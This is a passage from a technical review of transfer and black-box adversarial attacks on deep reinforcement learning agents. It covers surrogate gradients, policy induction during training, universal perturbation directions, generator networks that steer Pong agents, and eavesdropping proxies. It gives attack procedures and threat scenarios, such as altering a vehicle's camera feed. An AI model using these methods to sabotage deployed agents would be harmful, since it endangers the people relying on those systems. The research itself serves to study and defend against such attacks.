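The attack grew weaker as the attacker knew less. Attacks with full access did the most harm, those using a surrogate trained with the victim's algorithm did less, and those using a surrogate trained with a different algorithm did the least. In most games, however, even transfer across algorithms lowered the score significantly, especially at larger values of ε. Image classifiers had shown the same pattern. Huang and colleagues published the transfer results as curves, not tables, so the order of the three attacks is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

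The exception was the attack with an L1 budget. For most combinations of game and algorithm, L1 perturbations that transferred across algorithms did nearly as much harm as those made with full access. This version of FGSM ranks the pixels by the size of their gradients and pushes the top ones to the end of their range until it has used up the budget. The paper does not explain why these perturbations transfer so well, but its example of a fake ball in Pong suggests a reason. Any agent that plays Pong well has to find the ball, whichever algorithm trained it, while a faint pattern spread over the whole screen can depend much more on one network's weights. A person watching the screen could notice the altered pixels, however.

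The experiments did not compare transferred perturbations with random noise. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) later found that random noise alone harms Atari agents, so some of the damage from transferred perturbations may have nothing to do with the surrogate's gradient. But noise alone does not easily explain why the three attackers ranked as they did, since they all had the same budget. Transfer has since become one of several standard attacks, and *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists it alongside methods that imitate the victim's outputs.

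### Two networks trained on the same experience

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tested a case more favourable to the attacker. A DQN agent stores what it has seen and done in an experience memory and trains on random samples from it. Behzadan and Munir trained a second Q-network, with a similar architecture, on the first network's memory. The two networks had different weights but had learned from the same frames, which removed the main reason to expect agents to differ.

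The game was a version of Pong with three moves: up, down and stand still. At intervals during training, the researchers took 100 random observations from the memory and tried to make the first network choose a randomly selected move other than its preferred one. They used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which changes a small number of pixels that strongly affect the chosen output. JSMA succeeded every time, while FGSM's success rate fell by about one percent for every 100,000 training observations. More than 70% of the perturbations from each method also affected the second network.

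That figure counts single frames, not lost points or games. The paper does not make clear whether an attack succeeded only if the second network chose the attacker's move, or whenever its move changed. These two criteria differ less than they would for a classifier with 1,000 labels, because an agent that changes its move in this game has only two others to choose from.

Behzadan and Munir then used transfer in what they call a policy induction attack, which takes place while the victim is still learning. DQN adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) toward the target

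y = r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and Q̂ is an older copy of the network that the algorithm refreshes at intervals. By altering s′ before the victim sees it, an attacker can change which next action looks best, and so change what the victim learns.

The attacker first trains its own agent on a reward of its choice. It also creates a replica of the victim with random weights. Then, at every step of the victim's training, it does the following:

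1. It observes the current state, the victim's action, the reward and the next state.
2. It looks up the move that its own agent would make in the next state.
3. It computes a perturbation that makes the replica prefer that move.
4. It adds the perturbation to the next state and trains the replica on the result, so that the replica learns alongside the victim.
5. It shows the altered state to the victim.

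This attacker needs to know the victim's input format, its reward function, and roughly how often it updates Q̂, but not its weights. In the experiment, the attacker's reward was the negative of the Pong score, so it aimed to make the victim lose. The victim soon did worse than an agent trained without interference and kept losing until the experiment ended.

Losing at Pong is weak evidence that the victim adopted the attacker's policy, because an agent that has learned nothing also loses. A goal such as keeping the ball in play as long as possible would have distinguished between these explanations. The result is also weak evidence of how the attack would affect a victim that has finished training, since much of the damage may come from what the victim learned from the altered frames.

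### One perturbation for every frame

An FGSM attacker computes a new perturbation for each frame. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) asked whether a single perturbation could work for a whole game, and also on agents trained for other games or by other methods. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, here means a game.) Korkmaz calls a direction v high-sensitivity if a small, constant shift of every frame along v greatly reduces the agent's expected return, while a random shift of the same length has almost no effect. The definition uses the return because a change of action may be harmless, and it includes the comparison with noise that the 2017 experiments lacked.

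A linear policy shows how one vector can work in every state. Suppose that the policy scores each action a by the dot product w_a · s and takes the action with the highest score. The attacker picks an action b that is bad in many states and adds εw_b to every frame. The score of b then rises by ε‖w_b‖², and it rises by that amount in every state. If the other weight vectors are sufficiently different from w_b, the scores of the other actions rise by less than εα‖w_b‖² for some α below 1. An action that trailed by less than d takes the lead once

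ε(1 − α)‖w_b‖² ≥ d.

From then on the agent always chooses b. When the input has many dimensions, a random vector of the same length hardly changes the scores because it is nearly perpendicular to all the weight vectors. Korkmaz proves this for linear policies and considers it plausible that deep policies behave similarly.

The experiments used six Atari games and agents trained with double DQN (DDQN). To find a direction, Korkmaz took a random frame from one episode and searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the policy choose a non-optimal action. Korkmaz then rescaled this perturbation to a fixed L2 length and added it to every frame of a different episode. Gaussian noise of the same length did little harm. The search used either C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner), which penalises the squared L2 length of the perturbation, or ENR (elastic-net regularisation), which adds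 an L1 penalty that concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

The measure of damage is

impact = (S_max − S) / (S_max − S_min),

where S is the score under attack, S_max is the agent's normal score and S_min is its score when it takes the worst action in every state. An impact of 0 means no damage, and an impact of 1 means that the agent does as badly as it can. The figures are averages over ten episodes:

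| Game | New perturbation each frame (ENR) | One direction, same game (ENR) | One direction, another game (ENR) | One direction, another game (C&W) | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.304 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
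| TimePilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.966 | 0.045 |

The attacks in the first two columns of results require the victim's own policy, so those columns do not measure transfer between networks. They show that an attacker with brief access to the weights could compute one direction and keep using it. In five of the six games, the fixed direction did more damage than a new perturbation for each frame. The difference was largest in JamesBond, where new perturbations caused different mistakes in different frames, while the fixed direction kept pushing the agent toward the same action, which prevented it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the agent got stuck in a position it could have escaped with almost any other action.

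Korkmaz also counted which actions the agents switched to. In CrazyClimber, 70.8% of the changed actions became the same action, compared with 38.0% in BankHeist, 34.5% in JamesBond and 18.5% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, 27.9% became one of the two actions, out of 18, that move the player directly left. Korkmaz takes this as evidence that the directions correspond to non-robust features, the predictive but fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described in image data. If the agent uses such a pattern as a cue for moving left, adding the pattern to every frame will keep sending it left.

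### Directions borrowed from other games

The "another game" columns measure transfer because each direction comes from an agent trained on one game and is used against an agent playing another. With ENR, these directions had an impact of 0.312 to 0.993, far above noise in every game. In half of the games, a direction from some other game did about as much damage as one from the game itself, or more.

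With C&W the results were much less consistent. The borrowed direction was very damaging in RoadRunner and Pong and moderately damaging in JamesBond, but in the other three games it did less harm than Gaussian noise. The evidence that agents share sensitive directions across games therefore depends heavily on how the attacker looks for them. The better method concentrates the change in fewer pixels, and in Huang's experiments the L1 perturbations also transferred best across algorithms. Both sets of experiments suggest that concentrated perturbations transfer better between agents than diffuse ones, although neither was designed to test this.

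Another experiment used victims trained to resist attack by the method that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had proposed in 2020. The directions came from ordinary DDQN agents:

| Victim's game | Impact of Gaussian noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

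An attacker with an undefended Pong agent could make a defended one lose as badly as possible without seeing the defended agent's weights, so the defence did not remove the weakness the agents shared. Both agents use DDQN, one with an added defence, although Korkmaz describes this as transfer between training algorithms. Huang's transfer between DQN, TRPO and A3C covered a wider range of algorithms.

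A last test varied the architecture. In Pong, directions computed on one DDQN variant had an impact of 1.0 on all four variants, and directions from another game had an impact of 0.966 to 0.995. Noise had an impact of at most 0.075. The impacts of the directions are too close to the maximum to show whether some architectures share more of these directions than others. Pong may be a game in which one persistent error loses almost every point.

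Korkmaz concludes from these results that the sensitive directions belong to the training environments and do not depend on the algorithm or the architecture. The experiments don't fully support this conclusion. Every agent belonged to the DQN family and every game came from the same collection, so the common directions could also come from the way these networks process a screen. Korkmaz later reports in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the visual similarity of two games does not predict how well a direction transfers between them. Obvious visual resemblance is therefore unlikely to explain the transfer. Shared non-robust features remain a possible explanation, since people do not notice those patterns and a measure of perceived similarity could easily miss them.

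### Transfer between newer agents

Later experiments found similar transfer between other kinds of agent. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that attacks made for A2C, a relative of A3C, also markedly reduce the returns of agents trained with other algorithms, but need to perturb more often. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) changed the environment's starting state rather than the agent's observations. It trained five agents independently and tested each one on 40 harmful starting states found by attacking the other four. These states did less damage than those found by attacking the agent itself, but consistently more than random ones.

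Some recent agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, and use it to train their policy on imagined futures. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between four such agents from the Dreamer family on a task in which a simulated arm must reach a target. They used a multi-step version of FGSM and measured how far the victim fell short of the maximum score of 1,000, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.16. The other agents fell short by about 76% to 77% when the surrogate was a variant called Dreamer-InfoNCE, and by 55% to 56% when it was the original Dreamer. The choice of surrogate therefore mattered much more than the choice of victim.

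These percentages overstate the damage somewhat, because they include points that the victim would have missed without an attack. Random noise also hurts these agents, reducing their normal performance by between 18% and 40% when averaged over ten tasks from the same collection. But noise can't easily explain the gap between surrogates on a single task. Perturbations that targeted the agent's estimate of future reward or the spread of its action probabilities transferred best, and those that disrupted the world model's internal consistency transferred worst. This fits the earlier finding from image classifiers that networks differ more in their internal workings than in what they learn to do.

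### Chosen goals and attackers without the game

In nearly all these experiments, success means a lower score, and an agent can lose points in many ways. Making the agent carry out a particular plan requires specific actions, and transfer between classifiers was far less reliable when the attacker had to produce a chosen label. Suppose a transferred perturbation forces the intended action 70% of the time, a generous reading of Behzadan and Munir's figure. If a plan needs ten exact actions in a row and the successes are independent, it works in 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of attempts. This calculation is only illustrative, since many real plans leave room to correct a mistake at the next step, but a high success rate on single frames is not enough to establish long-term control.

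The consistent shifts in Korkmaz's experiments come closer to steering the agent, but the attacker did not choose the action in advance, and the measured outcome was again a lower score. The policy induction attack did target a chosen policy, but its victim was still learning. Tretschk and colleagues used gradients to make a fully trained agent collect an adversarial reward, but none of these experiments achieved this through transfer.

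They also provide little evidence about an attacker who cannot use the victim's training environment. Huang's attacker trains its surrogates in the same game, and the policy induction attacker watches every step of the victim's training. Korkmaz's directions from other games come closest to a test, because in principle an attacker could compute them without playing the victim's game. However, the perturbation length came from measuring how much noise the agents could tolerate, and the gap between ENR and C&W shows how much the results depend on which one the attacker uses, a choice the attacker could not check without trying both on the victim. Inkawhich and colleagues call unlimited access to the environment a "rather unrealistic assumption" and instead assume the attacker can eavesdrop on the victim as it plays.

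## A perturbation generator trained through the victim's gradients

To steer a trained agent to a chosen outcome, an attacker must find actions that lead there and then make the agent take them. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) treated these as separate problems in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their "enchanting attack", the attacker picks a target state in a game such as Ms. Pac-Man. A video-prediction network forecasts where a sequence of actions would lead, and the attacker searches batches of 2,000 sampled sequences for one that ends close to the target. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the victim takes the first action of that sequence, then plans again from the next frame in case the perturbation failed. The agents reached the target state more than 70% of the time, but the attacker had to compute every perturbation from the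 victim's network while the game was running.

Tretschk and colleagues combined planning and perturbation in one network, which they trained before the attack. They also replaced the target state with an adversarial reward, which is more flexible because it can describe either a state to reach or behavior the agent should keep up for as long as it plays.

### The generator's origin in image classification

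The network they used comes from *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017). Baluja and Fischer wanted to avoid calculating a new gradient for every image, so they trained a generator to turn an image x into an adversarial image x′ against a classifier with fixed weights. The generator's loss has two parts. One is the difference between x and x′, multiplied by a constant β. The other is the distance between the classifier's output for x′ and the attacker's target output, which ranks the chosen label first and keeps the other labels in their original order. Error derivatives pass backward through the classifier and into the generator to update the generator's weights.

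The images don't need correct labels. The best of five designs made Inception ResNet v2, a large ImageNet classifier, output the chosen label for 83% to 92% of images, depending on the label. Tretschk and colleagues call their version an Adversarial Transformer Network (ATN), which is unrelated to the transformer architecture used in language models.

### Two networks trained as one agent

In the 2018 attack, the ATN sits between the game and a DQN victim. At each step:

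1. The generator g receives the observation x, a stack of four greyscale frames, and outputs one number for each of the 28,224 numbers in x.
2. A clipping layer shrinks this perturbation if its L2 norm exceeds the budget.
3. The attack adds the perturbation to x and cuts off any value below 0 or above 1.
4. The victim scores each action for the altered observation, and the game carries out the action with the highest score.

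The generator and the victim together behave like a single DQN agent, which takes in a screen and puts out a score for every action. Tretschk and colleagues therefore trained the pair by ordinary Q-learning, with the attacker's reward in place of the game's. They kept the victim's weights fixed and let only the generator's weights, θ, change. For an observation x, an action a, the attacker's reward r_A and the next observation x′, the loss is

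L(θ) = (y − Q(x + g_θ(x), a))², with y = r_A + γ · max Q(x′ + g_θ⁻(x′), a′).

Here Q is the victim's network and θ⁻ is an older copy of the generator's weights. The target y otherwise has the same form as in ordinary DQN training. If sending the ball to a certain place earns a reward several steps later, y carries that reward back to the earlier frames, so the generator learns which actions to cause without a separate planner.

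The loss is low only if the victim's scores for the altered frames predict the attacker's reward, which is a stricter condition than getting the victim to prefer the action the attacker wants. The victim learned to output scores that predict winning points, and the generator has to find inputs that make the same fixed weights output scores that predict the attacker's reward instead.

### Where the victim's weights enter

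To update the generator, the attacker must know how the loss changes with θ. Write x̃ for the altered observation x + g_θ(x). Leaving out the two clipping steps, whose derivatives the attacker can calculate alone, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = −2 · (y − Q(x̃, a)) · **∂Q/∂x̃** · ∂g_θ/∂θ.

| Factor | What it measures | What the attacker needs for it |
|---|---|---|
| y − Q(x̃, a) | How far the victim's score is from the target | Its own reward and the victim's scores |
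| **∂Q/∂x̃** | How the score changes with each input number | **The victim's weights** |
| ∂g_θ/∂θ | How the perturbation changes with each generator weight | Only its own generator |

An example with one pixel and one generator weight shows the effect of the middle factor, the victim's slope. The pixel is x = 0.5 and the generator is g(x) = θx with θ = 0.1, so the victim's input is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The victim's score is 3 times its input, or 1.65, and the target is 2, which leaves an error of 0.35. The victim's slope is 3, and the generator's output changes by 0.5 per unit of θ. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ is therefore −2 × 0.35 × 3 × 0.5 = −1.05, so the attacker should raise θ.

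An attacker who can only read the victim's scores can tell that 1.65 is too low, but not whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the score. If the slope were −3, the attacker would need a smaller θ to correct the same error. In the real attack, the slope is a list of 28,224 numbers that changes with the observation and action. One backward pass through the victim's network computes the whole list for a given observation and action.

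The other ways training uses the victim don't require its weights. An attacker who can send the victim observations and read its scores can find out which action it takes and calculate the error. Training also replaces some of the victim's actions with random ones so that the pair explores the game. This is easy for an attacker running its own copy of the victim, but harder with somebody else's agent.

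After training, the attacker no longer needs the loss, the target or the chain rule. The attacker runs the observation through the generator and adds the output to the observation. Schott and colleagues therefore class the method as white-box during training and black-box during the attack. They contrast it with generators trained by reinforcement learning alone, which need only the victim's outputs.

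A surrogate could replace the middle factor in two ways, of which only the first is a plain test of transfer. The attacker could train the generator entirely against the surrogate and then use it on a victim the attacker has never queried. Alternatively, the attacker could let the real victim choose the actions during training and take only the gradient from a separate network, as *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) did with a network that estimates the victim's return under attack.

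### Eight Pong players and a new goal

Tretschk and colleagues tested the attack on Pong because agents can learn to play it almost perfectly, so a weak victim could not explain a successful attack. They attacked eight DQN agents. OpenAI had published three of them, trained on 200 million frames, and the researchers trained the other five on 80 million frames each. Late in training, OpenAI's agents tried random actions 1% of the time, and the others did so 10% of the time.

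The adversarial reward was one point whenever the ball hit the central fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the opponent's paddle was there. The ordinary game instead rewards an agent for sending the ball where the opponent can't reach it. The researchers trained a separate generator for each victim. They also trained five DQN agents from scratch on the centre reward alone to find out how well an agent could do without any other training.

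Each test ran for 40,000 frames with each of five random seeds. Without an attack, all eight victims won more than 100 points and collected about 100 centre points by accident while trying to win. The agents trained from scratch on the centre reward collected far more centre points but were not good at winning. Under attack, the eight victims collected centre points about as fast as the agents trained from scratch. Tretschk and colleagues published these results as curves averaged over agents.

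This is much stronger evidence of control than a drop in score, because noise can make an agent miss the ball but is unlikely to make it aim as well as an agent trained to do so. However, the experiment covers only one game and one adversarial reward, and that reward suits the victims' existing skills. An agent that sends the ball to the centre still has to follow and return it, which every victim already did well. Tretschk and colleagues say their method can impose an arbitrary reward, but they did not test a goal that required abilities the victim had never learned.

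### A baseline with a separate planner

Tretschk and colleagues adapted the policy induction attack of Behzadan and Munir as a baseline. One of the five agents trained on the centre reward chose an action for the current frame, and FGSM computed a perturbation to make the victim prefer that action. The original attack had used a replica of the victim and relied on transfer. Tretschk and colleagues instead gave the baseline the victim's own gradient, because their generator had also used it. This made the comparison fair but removed the only part of the experiment that could have tested transfer.

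| Victims | Frames in training | Planner's action imposed by FGSM | Centre reward under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's three agents | 200 million | 49% to 61% | Well below the generator's |
| The researchers' five agents | 80 million | 86% to 95% | About equal to the generator's |

In some of these successes, the victim might have chosen the planner's action anyway, because both agents have to follow the ball, but the difference between the groups is still large. Tretschk and colleagues suspect that longer training and a different schedule of random actions made OpenAI's agents more robust to FGSM. The groups differ in both respects, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

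All eight victims had learned the same game with the same algorithm, but the attack's success rate differed greatly between training schedules, even when it used the victims' real gradients. A surrogate trained on a shorter schedule than the victim's might therefore be a poor guide to the victim, and an attacker who has to train its own surrogate may be unable to find out how long the victim was trained.

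The generator worked on both groups. It had millions of frames to adjust to its victim, whereas FGSM takes one step from one gradient. The researchers suggest that this joint training explains why the generator still succeeded against OpenAI's agents. Because it is fitted closely to one victim, it may work less well on a different agent.

### How large the perturbations were

The main experiments used ε = 10⁻⁴, which looks ten times smaller than the budget of 0.001 with which Huang and colleagues halved many Atari scores. It is actually a much larger perturbation. Tretschk and colleagues multiply ε by the number of inputs to get the largest permitted L2 norm, p:

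p = 84 × 84 × 4 × ε = 28,224 × 0.0001 ≈ 2.82.

Huang and colleagues multiply ε by 168, the square root of the number of inputs, so their budget permits an L2 norm of 0.168, about 17 times less. A given ε permits an L2 norm 168 times larger in the 2018 paper than in theirs.

If the generator spread its budget evenly, each input would change by 2.82/168, or 0.0168. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is about 4 grey levels. The paper shows example perturbations at four settings:

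| ε | Largest L2 norm | Change per input if spread evenly | In grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.28 | 0.0017 | 0.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.85 | 0.0050 | 1.3 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.98 | 0.0118 | 3.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.82 | 0.0168 | 4.3 |

With the largest budget in the table, the generator could also turn 7 of the 28,224 pixel values from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. Tretschk and colleagues say perturbations at this setting are visible but would not disturb a human player.

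The centre reward rose as the researchers increased ε from zero to 10⁻⁵, so even a very small budget gave the attacker some control. Above 10⁻⁴ the results varied more, and they suspect that training became unstable. When the perturbation direction is fixed, a longer perturbation usually helps the attacker, but a generator has to learn how to use the extra length and may fail to.

A search over perturbation sizes found that the FGSM baseline worked best at ε = 10⁻⁵. The paper does not specify whether this number follows the same scaling. If it does, the baseline's perturbations had a tenth of the norm the generator was allowed. If not, they were probably even smaller. The comparison therefore uses a setting that suited each method rather than an equal budget for both.

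### Five assumptions and an untested idea

Tretschk and colleagues list five assumptions behind their attack. Transfer, if it worked, would bear on some of them and not on others:

| Assumption | What the researchers say about it | What successful transfer would change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient access to the victim during training | Restrictive, but work on transfer may help | Could remove it |
| Control over the victim's inputs | Possible by hacking sensors or altering the surroundings | Nothing |
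| Enough computing power to train the generator | Too much for many attackers, but one capable attacker is a serious threat | Nothing, and surrogates would add to the cost |
| The environment in which the victim trained | Future experiments might use different environments for the same task | Nothing directly, since surrogates need somewhere to train |
| A victim that doesn't change | An update means retraining the generator, but updates are not continual | Could spare the attacker from retraining after an update |

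Hacking a sensor would give an attacker slightly less control over the inputs than the generator has. The generator perturbs the whole stack of four frames, and each new frame stays in the stack for four successive observations, so the generator can alter the same frame in four different ways. Someone who tampers with a camera can alter each frame only once, before the agent adds it to the stack. A real attack would need either access to the processed input or a generator trained to alter each frame only once.

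The gradient assumption comes first in the list. The researchers note that much work on the transferability of adversarial examples was under way. They leave measuring how well those techniques would work for their adversary to future work, and don't predict the result.

The paper does not report testing each of its eight generators on the seven victims it had not trained with. Those 56 pairs would have required no new generators or agents, and testing them would have shown whether a generator trained with one victim can achieve a long-term goal against another at all. Even a good result would have covered only DQN agents with one architecture.

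### Why ordinary transfer results do not settle the question

Huang and colleagues measured lost points in their Atari experiments, but an attacker who wants the centre reward needs the agent to take a particular action in each frame, and that action changes as the ball moves. In the image experiments of Liu and colleagues, targeted perturbations made with a single surrogate almost never produced the chosen label on other networks. Pong is easier because it has only six joystick actions, and some of them must be equivalent because the paddle can only move up or down. The perturbation must still make a network that was not used to train the generator rank an action the attacker wants first.

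Mistakes can also add up over a game, as they can in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains that a learner who makes one mistake may then face observations quite unlike those in the expert's demonstrations, and so make more mistakes. A transferred generator would have a similar problem. It learned on the screens that its surrogate reached under attack, and a different victim that is unaffected by one perturbation may move the game to a screen the generator has rarely seen.

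*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a calculation for the worst case. If the learner makes a mistake with probability e at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps of a task of length H. For small e, the expected loss is roughly eH²/2. When e is 0.001, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps for a 100-step task and 18.8 for a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

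Pong is far from this worst case. The ball returns to play after every point, and a perturbation that fails in one frame can succeed in the next. When the FGSM baseline failed to impose the planner's action in 5% to 14% of cases, the victims still collected about as much centre reward as with the generator, but they collected much less when it failed in 39% to 51% of cases. An attack that transfers imperfectly to another Pong agent could therefore still work, but there would be less room for failure in a task where a single wrong turn is final, such as driving a vehicle to a certain address.

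The generator's fit to one victim is a more specific obstacle. Baluja and Fischer measured it for their digit classifiers, all trained on the same MNIST images. They first trained generators against a single network and tested the results on four others, then repeated the experiment with three networks in training. The figures show how often each network gave the chosen label:

| Network under attack | Generators trained on network 1 | Generators trained on networks 1, 3 and 4 |
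|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% (in training) | 93.6% (in training) |
| 2, same architecture as 1 | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| 3 | 16.1% | 88.1% (in training) |
| 4 | 7.7% | 82.7% (in training) |
| 5 | 28.9% | 64.1% |

Network 2 differed from network 1 only in its random starting weights, but the success rate fell from 82.5% to 15.7%. A surrogate with exactly the victim's architecture would therefore not have been enough. The attack trained through three networks did much better on the two left out of training, although it still succeeded far less often on them than on the three used in training. This result favours training a generator on several substitute agents before using it on an unseen one.

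When Baluja and Fischer halved the penalty on distortion, from β = 0.010 to β = 0.005, generators trained on three networks became more successful against all three but less successful against two unseen ones. Success against the unseen networks fell from 37.9% to 34.7% and from 70.2% to 64.1%. The differences are small and come from one experiment, but they suggest that the weaker penalty let the generators fit the training networks more closely. Szegedy and colleagues had improved transfer by enlarging perturbations without changing their directions, whereas a generator trained with a weaker penalty can also change the directions.

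Classifying digits involves no sequence of decisions, so these percentages cannot predict how an ATN would transfer between Pong agents.

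## Surrogates trained by watching the victim

The attacker in Huang and colleagues' experiments had to play the victim's game for millions of steps to train a surrogate agent. A real system's owner may keep its environment private, so Inkawhich and colleagues studied an attacker that can only eavesdrop on the victim. In their example, a self-driving vehicle sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, where a trained agent chooses each action and returns it over a separate channel. An attacker on the network might be able to read and alter the camera feed while encryption hides the actions, and the rewards may come from somewhere else.

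They call this a snooping attack and distinguish four attackers. All of them can read and alter the frames, and none of them can use the environment:

| What the attacker reads besides the frames | What it doesn't know | Network proposed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The victim's goal, or how many actions it has | One that predicts the next frame |
| Rewards | How many actions the victim has | One that predicts future reward |
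| Actions | Whether the victim is winning or losing | One that predicts the victim's action |
| Rewards and actions | The victim's weights and training method | Any of the above |

### Three proxies for one victim

Inkawhich and colleagues use "surrogate" only for an agent trained in the game itself, and call a network trained on recordings a "proxy". Their three proxies learn different tasks, and two of them don't output actions.

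The "psychic" is a network that predicts the next frame from the current one. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen. If the victim moves left, the next frame shows the paddle further left. To predict this frame well, the network must therefore predict the victim's move, even though the attacker has never seen a list of moves. It must also predict everything else that moves, such as the fish in the submarine game Seaquest, which makes its estimate of the victim's policy noisy.

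The "assessor" predicts how much reward the victim will collect from a given state onward:

V(s) ≈ E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow. The attacker waits for an episode to end, adds up the discounted rewards that came after each frame, and trains the network to predict the total. The agent learned its policy from these rewards, so the features that predict them should overlap with the features the agent uses.

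The "imitator" is a classifier that predicts the victim's action from a frame. The method resembles the substitute training that Papernot and colleagues used against image classifiers, except that an eavesdropper cannot choose which inputs the victim labels.

To attack the imitator with FGSM, the attacker treats its preferred action as correct, as Huang and colleagues did with their agents. The other two proxies output numbers, and comparing such an output with itself gives an error of zero and no useful gradient. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore add a small constant k to the output and treat the result as correct. For a squared error and an assessor estimate V(x), the gradient of the loss is then

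∇(V(x) − y)² = 2(V(x) − y)∇V(x) = −2k∇V(x), with y held fixed at V(x) + k.

If k is positive, the FGSM step changes the frame to lower the assessor's estimate. The perturbation doesn't target any particular action, so it harms the victim only if the pixels that lower the estimate also affect the victim's choice of action.

Earlier explanations of transfer relied on classifiers having boundaries in nearly the same places, but a network that predicts frames has no such boundaries. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest a weaker condition, namely that the proxy's input gradient has the same shape as the victim's. The ideal proxy would minimise

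(1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇J_proxy(xᵢ) − c·∇J_victim(xᵢ)‖

over N inputs, where each J is the loss of the network in question. The constant c allows for gradients of different lengths, since an attacker who scales every perturbation to a fixed budget only needs the direction. Nobody without the victim's weights can calculate this quantity, so it describes the aim and is not a training method. The researchers' bet was that a network trained on a related task would come to use the same parts of the screen in a similar way.

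### Results on four Atari games

The victims were DQN and PPO agents that played Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest from four stacked greyscale frames. The imitator and the assessor used an older, smaller network design than the victims did, because a real attacker would not know the victim's architecture. To train each proxy, the researchers let the victim fill a buffer with 100,000 states, then trained on the buffer for 30 passes in batches of 64. They refilled the buffer and repeated the process until they reached 2.5 million training iterations.

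If an iteration is one batch, this schedule uses about 53 buffers, or 5.3 million recorded steps. That is less than 3% of the 200 million steps that Huang and colleagues needed for each TRPO or A3C agent. Even so, an attacker would have to watch a victim that makes ten decisions a second for about six days to record that many steps.

In each test, the attacker perturbed every state, and the researchers averaged the victim's total reward over ten episodes. They tested five perturbation sizes under both the L∞ and L2 norms. As an upper bound for the proxies, they used an ordinary surrogate with the same design as the victim, trained in the same game.

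The imitator did about as much damage as this surrogate in all four games. The assessor generally needed a larger perturbation for the same effect. Inkawhich and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues' finding that more accurate models produce perturbations that transfer better, and note that a state's exact value is hard to predict when rewards are rare and vary a lot. The psychic was usually weaker than the surrogate and the imitator, which is unsurprising because its attacker sees only frames.

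The exception was Breakout, where the psychic roughly matched the imitator and the surrogate. The researchers attribute this to the game's predictability. In Pong, the victim does not control the opponent's paddle, but in Breakout only the ball moves independently, and it follows fixed rules. The psychic therefore mainly has to predict the victim's own move, which is almost the same task as the imitator's. This explanation is plausible but rests on one game out of four.

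They expected a stronger attack from a method that takes several steps and builds up momentum:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁.

Here xₜ is the frame after t steps, g is the accumulated direction, and μ sets how much of the earlier direction carries over. When the attacker knows the network's weights, repeated steps can correct for the curvature that a single FGSM step ignores. Against these victims, however, the iterated attack was not much better than a single step.

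Inkawhich and colleagues think the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the network that produced it. This would matter for the proxies because their losses differ so much from the victim's. The ordinary surrogates share the victim's loss, but their boundaries may still have different shapes because each agent generates its own training data. An attack that takes many steps is probably also more likely to end in a small hole that only one network has, like the one Liu and colleagues found.

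### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who perturbs every frame is easier to detect than one who perturbs only selected frames. Lin and colleagues had proposed attacking only when the victim's own scores strongly favor one action over another, but an eavesdropper doesn't have those scores. Although the imitator outputs a probability for every action, Inkawhich and colleagues argue that these probabilities don't distinguish important choices from unimportant ones, because the imitator was trained on only one policy and not on what the alternatives lead to.

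This attack needs both actions and rewards. A version of the psychic takes the current frame and a proposed action and predicts the next frame. The assessor then estimates the value of each predicted frame, and the attacker applies a softmax to these values. The attacker perturbs the real frame only if the gap between the highest and lowest softmax outputs reaches a threshold.

Suppose three actions in Pong have predicted values of 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, because the ball is close and one move would miss it. The softmax gives 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07, so the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities is 0.42. With the ball far away, the values might be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the gap is only 0.03. A threshold of 0.2 would select the first frame and skip the second.

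Over 30,000 time steps, this method did much more damage than perturbing frames at random times, but less than Lin and colleagues' rule applied to a surrogate that had learned the game by trial and error. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the assessor's unreliable estimates.

### Random noise as a baseline

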